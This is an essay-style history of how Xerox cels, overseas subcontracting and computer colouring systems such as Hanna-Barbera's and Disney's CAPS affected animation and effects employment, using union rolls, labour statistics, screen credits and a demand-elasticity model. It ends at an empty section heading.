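# What Digital Compositing and CGI Did to Film Production Employment

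## How film images were made by hand, and how to measure what machines changed

Computer-generated imagery (CGI) consists of images modelled, animated and rendered on a computer. Digital compositing combines separately made images into one frame, also by computer. From the 1980s onwards, film studios adopted both and dropped a great deal of work that people had done with pens, paint, miniature models and photographic film. Studios had already looked for savings before they adopted computers. Animation studios began to photocopy drawings in 1959, and later sent much of their drawing to cheaper studios overseas. Producers expected each change to save labour. Whether it reduced employment also depends on how many more images the studios ordered once images cost less.

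### The production line for a drawn film

Film runs at 24 frames a second, so even a short scene may need hundreds of drawings, as Disney Animation's *Filmmaking Process* points out. Studios coped by dividing the work. The animator drew the key poses, in rough pencil. An assistant did the clean-up, which meant redrawing the rough poses in a finished line and keeping the character's proportions the same throughout. An in-betweener drew the frames that fell between the poses. (The order varied. On Disney's *Bambi*, according to *Cleaning up and in-betweening the animator's "extremes"*, a magazine chapter from 1959, the key poses went through clean-up before anyone drew the in-betweens. Elsewhere clean-up came last.)

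Clean-up made animators' rough drawings usable for inkers and painters. Fallberg's *Animated Cartoon Production Today* (1942) explained that an inker would not know which of several pencil lines in a sketchy drawing she should trace, and a painter would not know where the colour should stop. Many animators regretted the result and thought their roughs had more life.

The next department was ink and paint. Wallace (1981) describes the steps in *Merging and Transformation of Raster Images for Cartoon Animation*. An inker traced each drawing onto a transparent sheet called a cel. A painter turned the cel over and coloured it from behind so the paint could not cover the lines. Other artists painted the backgrounds on card. The camera operator worked from an exposure sheet, a table listing the cels and background for every frame. He laid them under the camera, exposed one frame of film, and moved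 on to the next.

*Coloring the Kingdom* (Zohn, 2010), a history of the women who inked and painted cels at Disney in the 1930s and 1940s, puts their average speed at 8 to 10 cels an hour, so 100 women could finish less than a minute of screen time in a day. A minute holds 1,440 frames, a frame could hold several cels, and two people worked on every cel. If the day lasted eight hours, a minute of film took more than 800 hours of tracing and colouring, and a five-second shot took about 67.

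Thompson writes in *Quick–Like a Bunny!* that from the 1920s to the 1960s, studios confined women almost entirely to ink and paint, the lowest-paid work in the industry. Former inkers and painters told interviewers that supervisors timed them and that slow workers did not last. According to Zohn, a new woman at Disney in 1941 earned $18 a week and a top animator $300, although the studio estimated that inking took about five years to learn. Even at those wages, a department that spent 800 hours on a minute of film was an obvious place to look for savings.

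Fekete, Bizouarn, Cournarie and colleagues (1995) reported in *TicTacToon* that most professional studios still animated by hand, using a process that had changed little since the 1950s. Between 50 and 300 people produced tens of thousands of drawings for one feature or television episode.

### The production line for an effects shot

Visual effects are images that artists create or alter after filming. Special effects are physical effects on the set, such as explosions, rain and mechanical creatures. Older film credits and some official statistics use "special effects" for both. Visual effects began partly to save the labour of other film workers. Douglas Trumbull, who supervised the effects on *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Blade Runner*, recalls in Invention & Technology's *Star Wizards* that the old studios used visual effects to spend less on sets and keep productions on the lot.

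A matte shot joined live action to a painting, so an actor could appear in front of mountains the crew had never visited. For a travelling matte shot, the crew filmed moving actors or objects against a single-colour backing, and technicians then put any background they liked behind them. *Some Special Photographic Effects Used in Motion-Picture Production* (1955) gives both definitions. Matte painters usually worked on glass or on masonite, a kind of hardboard, according to the trade magazine VFX Voice. There were few of them. American Cinematographer counted five people in the matte painting and matte photography departments at Industrial Light & Magic (ILM), George Lucas's effects house, when it made *Return of the Jedi*.

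A film full of spaceships needed a larger organisation. In *Star Wars: Miniature and Mechanical Special Effects*, Dykstra (1977) follows one shot from the film through the whole effects shop. In the shot, one fighter chases another in a dive towards the surface of an enemy space station.

The effects team took the timing from Second World War dogfight footage and drew a storyboard that fixed the action down to the frame count. Model makers, who built 75 miniatures for the film, supplied the ships. A camera crew filmed the first fighter against a lit blue screen, using a motorised camera that could repeat a movement exactly, then repeated the movement to record only the engine glow. They filmed the second fighter, the surface and the stars separately, with matching movements. Artists in the rotoscope department projected the film one frame at a time onto a drawing surface and traced masks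 to hide the lamp stands. They also drew the seven laser beams in this volley, each lasting three to six frames, and the light that the beams would cast on the ships. A records department tracked every strip of film. The optical department then combined the strips on an optical printer, which is a projector and a camera facing each other. This shot needed 28 pieces of film at the printer, not counting extra masks. The film had about 365 such shots, and Dykstra put the number of separate elements at roughly 3,838, or between ten and eleven a shot.

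Model makers, camera crews, rotoscope artists and printer operators had different skills, and a machine that made one trade unnecessary could leave the others with as much work as before, or more.

### The employment identity

The number of people such work employs in a year follows from four quantities:

employment = titles made × shots per title × hours per shot ÷ hours per worker

Suppose studios make ten films a year with 100 effects shots each, and each shot takes 200 hours of work. That is 200,000 hours a year, or 100 workers at 2,000 hours each. If a machine halves the hours per shot, the studios need only 50 workers to make the same number of films and shots. But if directors respond by putting 200 shots in each film, or if studios make twice as many films, the total returns to 200,000 hours and all 100 workers keep their jobs.

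The last term, the hours each person works, can change headcount without any new machine. During the rush to finish *Snow White*, one of Zohn's inkers recorded 85 hours in a single week. A studio that can get 85 hours a week from each person instead of 40 needs fewer than half as many people. Freelance work has the opposite effect. If each artist finds only six months' work a year, the same total hours occupy twice as many people.

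### How much more will buyers order?

The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity is 2, a one per cent price cut raises the quantity bought by two per cent.

A simple rule for employment follows, given some strong assumptions. Write ε for the elasticity and suppose it is the same at every price. The number of shots bought is then proportional to price^(−ε). Suppose also that the whole saving reaches the buyer, so that price equals cost, and that labour is the whole cost. If wages stay put, cost per shot is proportional to hours per shot. Employment is proportional to shots multiplied by hours per shot, which makes it proportional to cost^(−ε) × cost, or cost^(1 − ε). So:

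new employment ÷ old employment = (new cost ÷ old cost)^(1 − ε)

Applied to the 1,000 shots and 100 workers above, when the cost of a shot halves, the rule gives:

| Elasticity | Shots ordered | Workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 141 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 200 |

Everything turns on whether the elasticity is above or below one. A faster machine makes the change bigger without altering its direction.

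The argument comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) by James Bessen, an economist at Boston University School of Law. Bessen sets output equal to labour times efficiency and, in a competitive market, price equal to the wage divided by efficiency. For small changes, a one per cent gain in efficiency then changes employment by ε − 1 per cent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Bessen wanted to explain why American textile, steel and car makers hired for decades while they automated, then shed workers for decades as they continued to automate. In the nineteenth century a cotton worker's hourly output rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so production required more than three times as much labour.

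Bessen's explanation is that demand becomes less elastic as a market fills up. By his estimates, which he calls very rough, elasticity fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. When a product is expensive, people buy it only for the uses they value most, and a price cut opens up many more uses. *Automation and jobs*, a shorter account by Bessen, gives the example of clothes. The average adult in the early 1800s had one set, and by the mid-twentieth century most people had full closets. Effects shots might have followed a similar course, with filmmakers using them first for spaceships and then, as the price fell, for cloudier skies and tidier streets. This is only an analogy, though, and estimates for textiles can't be used as the elasticity for film.

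The rule can fail if an effects house or a studio keeps the saving as profit, because the price then does not fall and nobody orders more. It can also fail because of foreign competition. Bessen's model overpredicts American textile jobs after 1995 and steel jobs after 1982, when imports took part of the market. A fall in film employment in Los Angeles could likewise mean that the work moved to another city, even while demand for it was growing quickly.

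The rule also applies to a whole product, while machines usually arrive in one department. Suppose ink and paint makes up 20 per cent of a film's cost and a machine halves its hours. The film becomes 10 per cent cheaper. With an elasticity of 2, studios make about 23 per cent more film, and every other department grows by that much. Ink and paint still shrinks by 38 per cent, and would keep its headcount only if the elasticity were about 6.6. So an industry can add jobs overall while one of its departments loses them.

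People in a department like that are also exposed because their job consists of a single task. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that a firm gains most from automating a task when no other human task remains in the job, because it then saves the entire wage. Cel painters only painted cels, while an animator's job combined acting, timing, composing and drawing.

Bessen's result also depends on automation being partial. If a machine does the whole job, each shot takes no human hours, so making more shots creates no work for people. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) gives some idea of what happens between partial and full automation by simulating a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for positions. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple rule predicts more jobs, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. At elasticities of 4 and 8, it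 rose by 0.7 and 0.3 points. The AI systems filled many of the new positions as well as some of the old ones, so demand had to be much stronger to keep human employment steady. These results are simulated, not measured, but they suggest treating an elasticity of one as the minimum workers would need.

### Three records of employment

No regular data series records hours of work per shot, the quantity that machines change most directly. Historians of film employment therefore have to work from headcounts, of which there are three main kinds.

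Union membership rolls go back furthest. The Animation Guild, Local 839 of the stage employees' union IATSE, represents animation workers, mainly in Los Angeles. Its membership falls when a studio moves work to another country, even if the industry as a whole is hiring. It also rises when the union organises an existing workplace. If a studio of 200 people signs a contract, the guild gains 200 members but employment doesn't change. For visual effects, the rolls are close to useless over most of the period. As late as 2018, the veteran supervisor Richard Edlund said in VFX Voice's *VFX Screen Credits* that effects supervisors had no union or guild behind them, and the magazine found that most people in the trade wanted collective bargaining power but doubted they could get it.

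The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys employers nationwide, which removes the regional problem. In May 2020 it estimated that 26,460 people worked as "special effects artists and animators". The estimate leaves out the self-employed, a serious gap in a trade that hires film by film. It also includes people who make computer games, music videos and commercials. Only 8,220 of the total, or 31 per cent, worked in the film and video industries, and 5,300 worked for software publishers. Job growth in games could therefore hide job losses in film. The relative standard error was 5.4 per cent, so a year-to-year change of a few per cent may be noise.

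The bureau's annual pay figures assume full-time work all year. It multiplies the average hourly wage by 2,080 hours. For film and video, $50.80 an hour becomes $105,670 a year, but an animator who finds six months' work at that rate earns about half as much.

Screen credits are the only one of the three that ties people to particular films, and they cover work done in different countries. In *How has the average Hollywood movie crew changed?*, Follows used them to trace the growth of the average crew from 350 people in 1997 to 620 in 2016. He acknowledges that this method counts someone who worked for one day the same as someone who stayed for months, and counts someone who did two jobs as two people. Studios also often limit how many names each effects house may submit. Artists left out can add themselves to IMDb as "uncredited", and Follows includes those entries. He assumes that few people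 are missing altogether, but says he has no proof.

The limits on credits probably bias the count downward. John Knoll, then ILM's chief creative officer, told VFX Voice that the restrictions get tighter as crews get bigger. If so, credits understate the growth of effects work, especially on the largest films. Knoll also said that an ILM film occupied 300 to 400 people for a year and a half, far longer than the live-action shoot. Counting names doesn't measure how long people worked.

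Over longer periods the bias runs the other way, because crediting customs changed and only part of the growth in credits reflects larger crews. In the 1950s a film might list 40 people and leave out the head of effects, as *High Noon* did. By 1982 *Tron* credited nearly 300 people who never appeared on screen, and the *New York Times* was reporting that even assistant cooks and secretaries were now credited.

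## Photocopied drawings, overseas studios and the first computer painting, 1959 to 1988

In the late 1950s Disney adapted the office photocopier to do its inkers' work. In xerography, the process a copier uses, a camera projects a drawing onto a plate charged with static electricity, and the light drains the charge everywhere except along the dark pencil lines. Black powder sticks to those lines, and an office copier then transfers the powder to paper. Ub Iwerks, who first animated Mickey Mouse and later invented camera equipment for the studio, patented ways of putting the powder on cels.

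The Walt Disney Family Museum's *The Making and Impact of One Hundred and One Dalmatians* dates the first serious trials of photocopied drawings to before May 1957. Disney used the process for a few scenes of *Sleeping Beauty* (1959), then for the short *Goliath II* (1960), and then for all of *One Hundred and One Dalmatians* (1961).

The copier replaced tracing by hand, but the cels were still painted as before. A few inkers also stayed on to make small corrections before the copying, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How 'One Hundred and One Dalmatians' Saved Disney*. Phyllis Craig, who painted and inked at Disney in the 1950s, said in an interview reprinted by Korkis (2019) in *Animation Anecdotes* that tracing had often taken longer than painting. Two kings in *Sleeping Beauty* needed about 16 colours of ink, while the copier drew a whole character in black, brown or grey.

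Assistants also lost some clean-up work. The Disney animator Andreas Deja told Smithsonian that many lines in *Dalmatians* were the animators' own, not an assistant's cleaned-up version. Animators were delighted to see their drawings on screen, but Walt Disney, who had spent years trying to make outlines disappear, disliked the look.

### What the copier saved

Laughing Place's *"101 Dalmatians" 60 Years Later* (2021) quotes Chuck Jones, best known for his Looney Tunes cartoons at Warner Bros., as saying that Disney made *Dalmatians* for "about half" of what it would have cost to animate all the dogs and spots by hand. He explained that the animators drew eight or nine cycles of running dogs, and the studio copied them larger or smaller and scattered them at random through the crowd. So the copier saved animators' drawing time as well as inkers' tracing time.

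Jones worked for a rival studio, and he was comparing the film with a hypothetical version drawn by hand. Nobody would have paid people to draw 101 spotted dogs that way (Jones joked that only Disney would attempt it at all), so many of the hours in that saving would never have been worked.

A comparison with real films gives a smaller figure. *Sleeping Beauty* cost $6 million and *Dalmatians* between $3.6 million and $4 million, a fall of 33 to 40 per cent. The copier can't be credited with all of that fall, because *Sleeping Beauty* took six years and had unusually elaborate widescreen backgrounds, while *Dalmatians* had flat, simple ones. *Dalmatians* also had only one story man, Bill Peet, where earlier features had used far more. According to the Family Museum, *Sleeping Beauty* cost twice as much as *Alice in Wonderland*, *Peter Pan* or *Lady and the Tramp*, so Disney had been making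 features with hand-inked cels for about $3 million only a few years before.

### From 551 people to 75

Two popular histories give different causes for the same cut in Disney's animation staff. The Vintage News (2021) reports that the staff fell from 551 to 75 and attributes the layoffs to the failure of *Sleeping Beauty*. Laughing Place reports a fall from "over 550" to 75 and says the Xerox process was "reportedly" the cause. Neither gives the dates of the two counts or the departments they cover.

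The number of inkers limits how many of the job losses the copier can explain. Craig remembered that Disney laid off all but two or three of them. The only figure for how many there had been is weak. A reader of the newsletter Animation Obsessive commented that the inking staff fell from around forty, mostly women, to two. If that is right, the copier accounts for about 38 of the 476 lost jobs, or 8 per cent. If there were really three times as many inkers, it accounts for about a quarter. The copier also saved some clean-up and in-betweening, but it saved no work for background painters, layout artists or the people who coloured cels. Most of the cut must have come from the studio's decision to make less animation.

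Weak ticket sales are enough to explain that decision. By the Family Museum's figures, *Sleeping Beauty* grossed $5.3 million, less than it cost. The museum says Walt Disney cut the animation staff "significantly" afterwards. His brother Roy suggested closing the department and concentrating on television. Disneyland was making money by then, and the company no longer depended on cartoons.

The two causes can't be separated completely. Disney was testing the copier two years before *Sleeping Beauty* failed, so the copier would probably have replaced some inkers anyway, but the film's loss made a cheap process urgent. The copier may also have saved jobs in the other departments, since *Dalmatians* grossed $14 million and quieted the talk of closure. Disney still released fewer single-story animated features, three in the 1960s compared with five in the 1950s. In the employment identity, both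 hours per drawing and the number of titles fell.

### Who the inkers were

Nearly all the inkers were women, and they ranked above the painters. Disney kept their department apart from the men who animated, and other staff called it "the Nunnery". Craig recalled that most painters didn't know how a cartoon was made because they never met anyone from another department. Animation Offshoring's *Disney's Ink and Paint Department* (2016) quotes a Disney letter describing the creative work as "entirely performed by young men".

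Disney offered the laid-off inkers jobs on the Xerox crew, or a return to painting for those who had done it before. Craig said the inkers were very upset because they saw the copier as production-line work. A few moved to WED, the company that designed Disneyland's attractions, and one of the best became a supervisor there. Inking almost vanished as a trade, but some inkers stayed on the payroll in work they considered a step down.

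### Television sends its drawing abroad

Television producers had found a cheaper method that needed no machine, which was to use fewer drawings. William Hanna and Joseph Barbera had made *Tom and Jerry* cartoons at MGM for $45,000 to $65,000 each. After MGM dismissed them in 1957, the best offer they could get was $2,700 for a five-minute cartoon. Barbera told the Los Angeles Times (*Saturday Morning Turf Now Being Invaded*, 1985) that they met that price by using 800 or 900 drawings instead of the 26,000 they had once used. In this technique, called "limited animation", characters hold still while a mouth or an arm moves. Their new company, Hanna-Barbera Productions, went on to make more than 250 television series.

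Studios had few drawings left to cut, so they next looked to lower the cost of each one. During the 1970s Los Angeles studios began sending work to subcontractors abroad, which the unions called "runaway production." By 1985 Hanna-Barbera was designing its characters and making the key drawings in Los Angeles, while studios it partly owned in Australia and Taipei did the rest of the animation. Disney was having its first Saturday-morning series made in Korea and Japan.

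Taiwan Today's *A Mickey Mouse Business* (1990) reported that in Taiwan the local studio did the drawing, colouring and photography, while the foreign producer supplied the concept, story and soundtrack. *A Bedrock of U.S. Cartoon Production* (1995), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, found that American studios sent storyboards and recorded voices to the Philippines. Filipino artists then drew, painted and filmed about 20,000 sketches for each half-hour episode, mostly by hand, and sent the film back for music and sound effects. In-betweening, clean-up, ink and paint and camera work had all left Los Angeles, along with much of the animation.

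The prices below come from different years and may not cover exactly the same steps, but the gap is large.

| Place and year | Cost of an episode | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan, 1990 | $56,000 (25 minutes) | Taiwan Today |
| Philippines, 1995 | $130,000 (half-hour slot) | Los Angeles Times |
| United States, 1995 | at least $500,000 (half-hour slot) | Los Angeles Times |

Filipino animators earned about $1,200 a month in 1995, more than the country's annual income per person of $800. The jobs paid well by local standards, but no Los Angeles studio could match the low labor costs.

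Disney had *DuckTales* made in Tokyo, but its vice-president of television animation, Michael Webster, told the Los Angeles Times that a rising yen had pushed costs up by 40 per cent and the work was no longer cheaper there (*The Duck Stops Here*, 1987). He said Disney went to Japan because Los Angeles had far too few artists and because Japanese crews worked six-day weeks of at least ten hours a day. In 1985 Bud Hester, the business representative of Local 839, had blamed the shortage on outsourcing, saying the industry could have trained and promoted people at home if Hanna-Barbera had not started sending work overseas. Barbera replied that his studio could do the finest animation in the world in Los Angeles, but nobody would pay for it.

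### The strikes of 1979 and 1982

Local 839 struck the television studios in 1979 and won in two weeks. The new contract's "runaway clause" guaranteed local employment before a studio could subcontract work outside Los Angeles County, according to The Animation Guild's *The '50s through the '90s*. Disney took no part, since it had never sent work overseas.

Three years later the studios wanted the clause removed. Steve Hulett, then a Disney story writer and later the union's business representative, describes the strike meeting that followed in *Mouse in Transition*. About 350 members came, and two-thirds voted yes. The union's president told them that there would be a second vote before any walkout, but none was held.

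The strike began in early August 1982 and lasted ten weeks. Picketers heard that artists were drawing storyboards at home for Hanna-Barbera and sending them in by messenger. Overseas studios needed storyboards before they could start, so these artists were probably helping the studios keep work flowing abroad. At Disney, strikers learned that they could resign from the union and return to work without penalty, and 96 of them did, about half the animation staff. The president of the parent union, IATSE, then ordered the local to call off the strike and take whatever contract it could get, and the local lost the runaway clause.

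Most television animation and ink and paint then went overseas, though the guild's history overstates this slightly in saying "virtually all" of it did. The same history records that Filmation, a television studio that did all its work in the United States, stayed open until 1988, and Hanna-Barbera was still colouring cartoons in Los Angeles in 1986.

### What the membership rolls record

The Los Angeles Times' *Cartoon Writers Hope to Ink Union Contract* (1988) reported in October 1988 that Local 839 had 1,000 members and had lost more than half its membership in five years, which implies more than 2,000 members in about 1983. The guild's history puts the low point at 800 in 1987. The Animation Guild's *2013* (2014), a post on the union's blog, gives 700 active members for the late 1980s. The figures may differ because some counts include members without work.

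A fall from over 2,000 to 800 is a loss of at least 60 per cent. The *Times* blamed the shift of labour-intensive work to the Far East, and the timing fits, because the steepest losses came after the union lost its clause. Machines could not have caused the fall, because only Hanna-Barbera had computers for colouring cartoons, and they handled only part of its work.

The rolls probably exaggerate the loss of jobs in Los Angeles, though. The busiest cartoon company in 1988 was DIC Enterprises, in Burbank, which had no union contract and had defeated organising drives by Local 839 in 1984 and 1988. An artist who left Hanna-Barbera for DIC dropped off the rolls without losing a job. Demand was also slipping by then. The *Times* described a glut of cartoons, competition from cable channels and lower spending by toy companies.

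### A computer for colouring cels

Marc Levoy began working on computer animation as an architecture student at Cornell University, as he recounts in Stanford University's *1976 Charles Goodwin Sands Memorial Medal*, a page about his student prize. His first program, in 1976, did in-betweening. An artist drew two key poses with the same number of strokes, and the computer moved each stroke in a straight line from its first position to its second. By 1978 he had added colouring and the assembly of finished frames.

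Colouring gave the largest saving. A video camera scanned the pencil drawing into the computer. The artist chose a colour and pointed to one spot inside an outline, and the program spread the colour from pixel to pixel until it met a line, as the paint bucket in Photoshop does. Wallace, who later joined Levoy's team at Hanna-Barbera, reported that this cut colouring time tenfold.

The computer then stacked the coloured drawings over the background, which had been the camera operator's job. Each pixel had an opacity, *a*, between 0 for clear acetate and 1 for solid paint, and the program worked out the combined colour as:

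result = *a* × top colour + (1 − *a*) × bottom colour

In-between values occurred only at the edges of painted areas, where they kept the outline from looking jagged. Real acetate dims whatever lies beneath it, which limited how many cels a camera operator could stack, but the computer had no such limit.

Levoy and his adviser first offered the system to Disney, where several animators who had been there since the 1930s refused it. Disney developed its own digital painting system a few years later. Hanna-Barbera accepted the offer. By Levoy's account, the company was close to ending domestic production because of labour costs and saw the computer as a way to keep it going. The union did not believe this and disliked the prospect of computers, which Levoy says led to the 1982 strike.

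Neither Hulett nor the guild's history mentions computers as a cause. Hulett attended the strike meetings, and the speeches he reports are all about work going overseas. The computers also came too late to play the part Levoy gives them. *Computers to the rescue?*, published in the Christian Science Monitor in October 1986, says they had been developed three years earlier, after the strike. The dispute was over runaway production, though fear of computers may have hardened opinion at Hanna-Barbera.

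Afterwards the artists learned to use the system. The Monitor's reporter watched them colour the Smurfs by moving an electronic pen to an outline and pressing a button. At its peak in the late 1980s the system handled a third of Hanna-Barbera's domestic output, and it stayed in production until 1996. According to Levoy, American labour eventually became too expensive even for a computerised production line, and the company sold the system to James Wang's studio in Taiwan.

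### Why a tenfold saving was not enough

Subcontracting saved more than the computer did, because it made every step cheaper, while the computer made only one step ten times faster. At 1995 prices, a Philippine episode cost about 26 per cent as much as an American one. Suppose that a computer cuts the cost of the steps it can speed up to a tenth, and that those steps make up a share *s* of an episode's cost. The American episode then costs 1 − 0.9*s* of what it did before. To match 26 per cent, *s* would have to be 82 per cent, and colouring and camera work made up a far smaller share than that. Most of the rest was drawing, which people still did by hand.

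With a more realistic share of 30 per cent, and ignoring the price of the computers, the costs compare like this:

| | Coloured by hand | Coloured by computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 100 | 73 |
| Overseas | 26 | 19 |

The computer saves 27 in Los Angeles and only 7 overseas, so a studio with cheap labour has less reason to buy one. That changed in Taiwan as wages and the currency rose. Wang's studio, trading as Cuckoo's Nest and half owned by Hanna-Barbera, laid off 200 people in Taipei in 1991. Like Hanna-Barbera in Los Angeles, it turned to both offshore labour and computers. It opened a branch in mainland China and kept some workers it would otherwise have dismissed by training them to operate computers.

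### The jobs on the other side of the Pacific

Cuckoo's Nest employed 800 people in 1990. In Manila, four large animation companies that had opened since about 1985 employed more than 1,700 by 1995. In Korea, AKOM alone employed 1,500 in the mid-1990s, according to Kidscreen's *Service Scope* (2005). These counts total about 4,000 jobs, more than three times the roughly 1,200 members Local 839 had lost, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the counts come from different years and the companies also worked for European clients. But large numbers of people were still doing this work by hand.

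Some of the Asian jobs existed only because the work was cheap, so Los Angeles would not necessarily have had 4,000 more jobs if the runaway clause had survived. AKOM's 1,500 people produced 25 half-hour episodes a month, or one for every 60 person-months. At that rate, the first 65 episodes of *DuckTales* would have occupied 325 people, about two-fifths of the guild's 1987 membership, for a year. At American prices, broadcasters would have ordered fewer episodes, or episodes with even fewer drawings.

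Jobs at the overseas studios were no safer than the ones in Los Angeles. The founder of Filmation, quoted in Cartoon Research's *Animation Anecdotes 230*, had already seen work move from Japan to Korea, then to Taiwan and sometimes the Philippines. By 2005 AKOM had 120 employees and made three half-hours a month, because studios in India and China were underbidding it. One of Korea's former customers, the Canadian company Funbag, had moved a series to India. It had then begun making cheap animation in its own Ottawa studio with Flash, software that could do enough of the drawing for a company in a high-wage country to bring the work home.

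## Digital painting and the boom in hand-drawn features, 1986 to 1999

Hanna-Barbera's computer coloured drawings ten times faster than painters could, but television animation work still left Los Angeles. Disney began colouring its feature films by computer in 1989, using the Computer Animation Production System (CAPS), and its animation staff grew for years afterwards. Pixar, a small graphics company that had just split from George Lucas's film company, wrote the graphics software for CAPS, and Disney's engineers built most of the rest.

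Two of Pixar's founders, Ed Catmull and Alvy Ray Smith, had worked on the idea in the 1970s at the New York Institute of Technology. Smith recalled in an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2010) that their patron there, Alexander Schure, expected to turn on the computers one day and fire all the animators. Catmull and Smith told him that computers could improve "the grunt part" but couldn't do the art. They also visited Disney every year, without success until Michael Eisner and Frank Wells took over the company in 1984. After 18 months of negotiation, Disney made a first payment of $1 million in 1986, according to Smith's *PIXAR = "To make pictures"*.

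### From pencil drawing to film

Disney kept CAPS secret for years before letting in a trade journalist, Barbara Robertson, in 1994. She found that animators still drew every character in pencil and background artists still used paint, but nearly everything after that happened on computers. *Some info on Disney's CAPS system* (Ong, 1995) is her article, retyped by a reader for an online discussion group.

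Scene planners scanned the pencil drawings at low resolution and entered the exposure sheet, along with the camera moves for every frame. Checkers then played the scene as a loop and looked for mistakes, such as a lion cub's shadow that stayed in view after the cub ran behind a rock. They also looked for gaps in the pencil lines that could let colour leak out of a shape, as the former Disney coordinator Dennis Blakey recalls in *CAPS at Feature Animation*.

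Once a scene was approved, a motorised scanner captured the drawings and painted backgrounds at high resolution, following instructions in the exposure sheet. Artists in the "color model" department chose the colours for the scene, and painters applied them to each drawing on screen, filling areas and tinting the outlines.

Computers then combined the layers, using the same kind of opacity calculation as the Hanna-Barbera system, and added any blur, dust or fog that the exposure sheet specified. A final checker watched the result at full resolution, and a film recorder exposed the frames onto film. Together the departments finished at least 300 feet a week, so an 80-minute feature, which is 7,200 feet long, took up to 24 weeks.

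### Fewer cels, and the people who had painted them

CAPS ended the work of copying drawings onto cels, painting the cels and photographing them for Disney features. It also changed jobs that survived. Final checkers no longer sorted cels and backgrounds and flipped through them by hand. Colour designers, who had prepared about nine palettes for a typical film, could now prepare one for every scene. Disney also needed people to run the scanners and film recorders, and engineers to keep rewriting the software.

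Some painters moved to computers. Carmen Sanderson, who had joined Disney straight from high school in 1945, showed Robertson how she coloured drawings on screen. Her case doesn't show how many of her colleagues did the same.

The number of painting jobs at stake was probably modest, though. CAPS processed 11,000 "frame levels" a week, or 264,000 over 24 weeks. Each was one layer of one frame, roughly what a cel used to hold. Zohn gives a rate of 8 to 10 cels an hour for Disney's inkers and painters in the 1930s and 1940s. At that rate, painting 264,000 cels by hand would occupy 13 to 17 people for a year. The photocopier had already replaced most of the tracing. This rough estimate relies on an old working speed and leaves out camera work and corrections, but even five times as many painters would be fewer than 90 people.

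A little cel painting survived because collectors wanted cels. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Disney sold 350 cels and backgrounds from *The Little Mermaid* for $1.2 million. *Beauty and the Beast* produced no cels, so Disney had some made to sell. Cartoon Brew's *Disney’s Quartet Of Remaining Ink And Paint Artists* later reported that only four people at the company still practised the craft.

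### Why the films did not get cheaper

Pixar's summary of the CAPS project, included in the DIX Project's *The Caps Project*, gives its primary goal as "to reduce the cost of Disney-quality animation". David Wolf of the CAPS team said more cautiously that Disney wanted to slow the rising cost of production and give artists back tools they had lost, according to Animation Obsessive's *When Disney Went Digital*. Another member of the team later said the films cost about as much as they had before CAPS, because artists "thought of new things to do" with it.

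Multiplane shots are the clearest example. In these, the artists separate the scenery into layers and move them at different speeds, which gives a sense of depth. The old method used sheets of glass stacked under a camera. Peter Schneider, the president of Disney Feature Animation, told Robertson that *The Little Mermaid* had only three such shots because "that's all we could afford". (Animation Obsessive gives the number as three or five.)

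| | Before CAPS | With CAPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplane shots in a film | three to five (*The Little Mermaid*) | hundreds (*The Lion King*) |
| Layers of art in a multiplane scene | seven at most | sometimes 50 to 100 |
| Colour palettes in a film | about nine | up to one per scene |
| Coloured outlines | the most important characters only | 10 to 12 colours on some characters |

If "hundreds" means at least 200, *The Lion King* had at least 40 times as many multiplane shots as *The Little Mermaid*. Disney would have spent less on these shots in total only if each one cost less than a fortieth as much as before.

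Painters used some of the time they saved to add detail. They blended colour into Belle's cheeks in *Beauty and the Beast*, and into noses, legs and ears on later films. The department's manager called this "an extra step, but it's worth it." Schneider said artists would keep pushing until somebody told them to stop, and that Disney mostly let them continue.

Wired's *The Toy Story Story* (1995) called CAPS a "cost-saving program", and CAPS very likely did cut the cost of ink and paint. But that saving need not have made films cheaper overall. Suppose colouring and camera work take $10 of every $100 in a film's budget, and a computer reduces that to $4. If the directors spend the other $6 on extra layers and effects, the film still costs $100.

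Replacing painters would also have saved little money. At a generous $50,000 a year each, 17 painters cost $850,000, less than 3 per cent of the $30 million budget of *The Swan Princess*, an independent feature described in the Los Angeles Times' *New Animation Boom Creates Hot Demand for Artists* (1994). The same sum would buy about six of the machines Pixar sold for colouring drawings, which originally cost $135,000 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *Pixar image computer*. Pixar's plan for Disney called for 55 to 110 workstations, though some may not have needed such a machine, and Disney could spread the expense over several films.

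The first film made entirely with CAPS, *The Rescuers Down Under* (1990), probably saved nothing. Disney started production before anyone had tested the software properly. The software was slow and full of bugs, and colours varied from one computer to the next. Schneider remembered people being there 24 hours a day for weeks.

### From 125 people to 1,500

Disney had 125 animation employees in 1985 and 1,500 by 1995, according to The Animation Guild. The larger number probably includes Disney's animators in Florida and Paris, because the Los Angeles Times put the Burbank unit at 700 in September 1994.

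Disney's main animation studio released four features in the nine years from 1980 to 1988 and ten in the eleven years from 1989 to 1999, so its yearly rate roughly doubled. If staff grew twelvefold, the labour behind each film grew about sixfold, and even on the Burbank figure alone it nearly tripled. In the employment identity, most of the growth therefore came from hours per film, which CAPS was meant to reduce. *The Hunchback of Notre Dame* (1996) took a team of 600 three years, according to The Independent's *You just can't get the staff*. With crews of that size and rising pay, the claim that films cost no more than before CAPS can hardly apply to the later 1990s.

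The guild's membership rose from 800 in 1987 to nearly 3,000 in the late 1990s. Disney's features account for only part of this increase of about 2,200. The Burbank unit had added about 575 people by 1994, roughly a quarter of the increase, and Florida's artists had a separate local from 1993. The rest of the increase came from Disney's later hiring, its rivals and television.

Both counts also start from a low point. The guild had more than 2,000 members in about 1983, so by the late 1990s it had grown by less than 50 per cent. Most of the new members had not belonged before. The studios were recruiting people who could draw characters and plan scenes, and the television ink-and-paint jobs stayed abroad.

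### The bidding for animators

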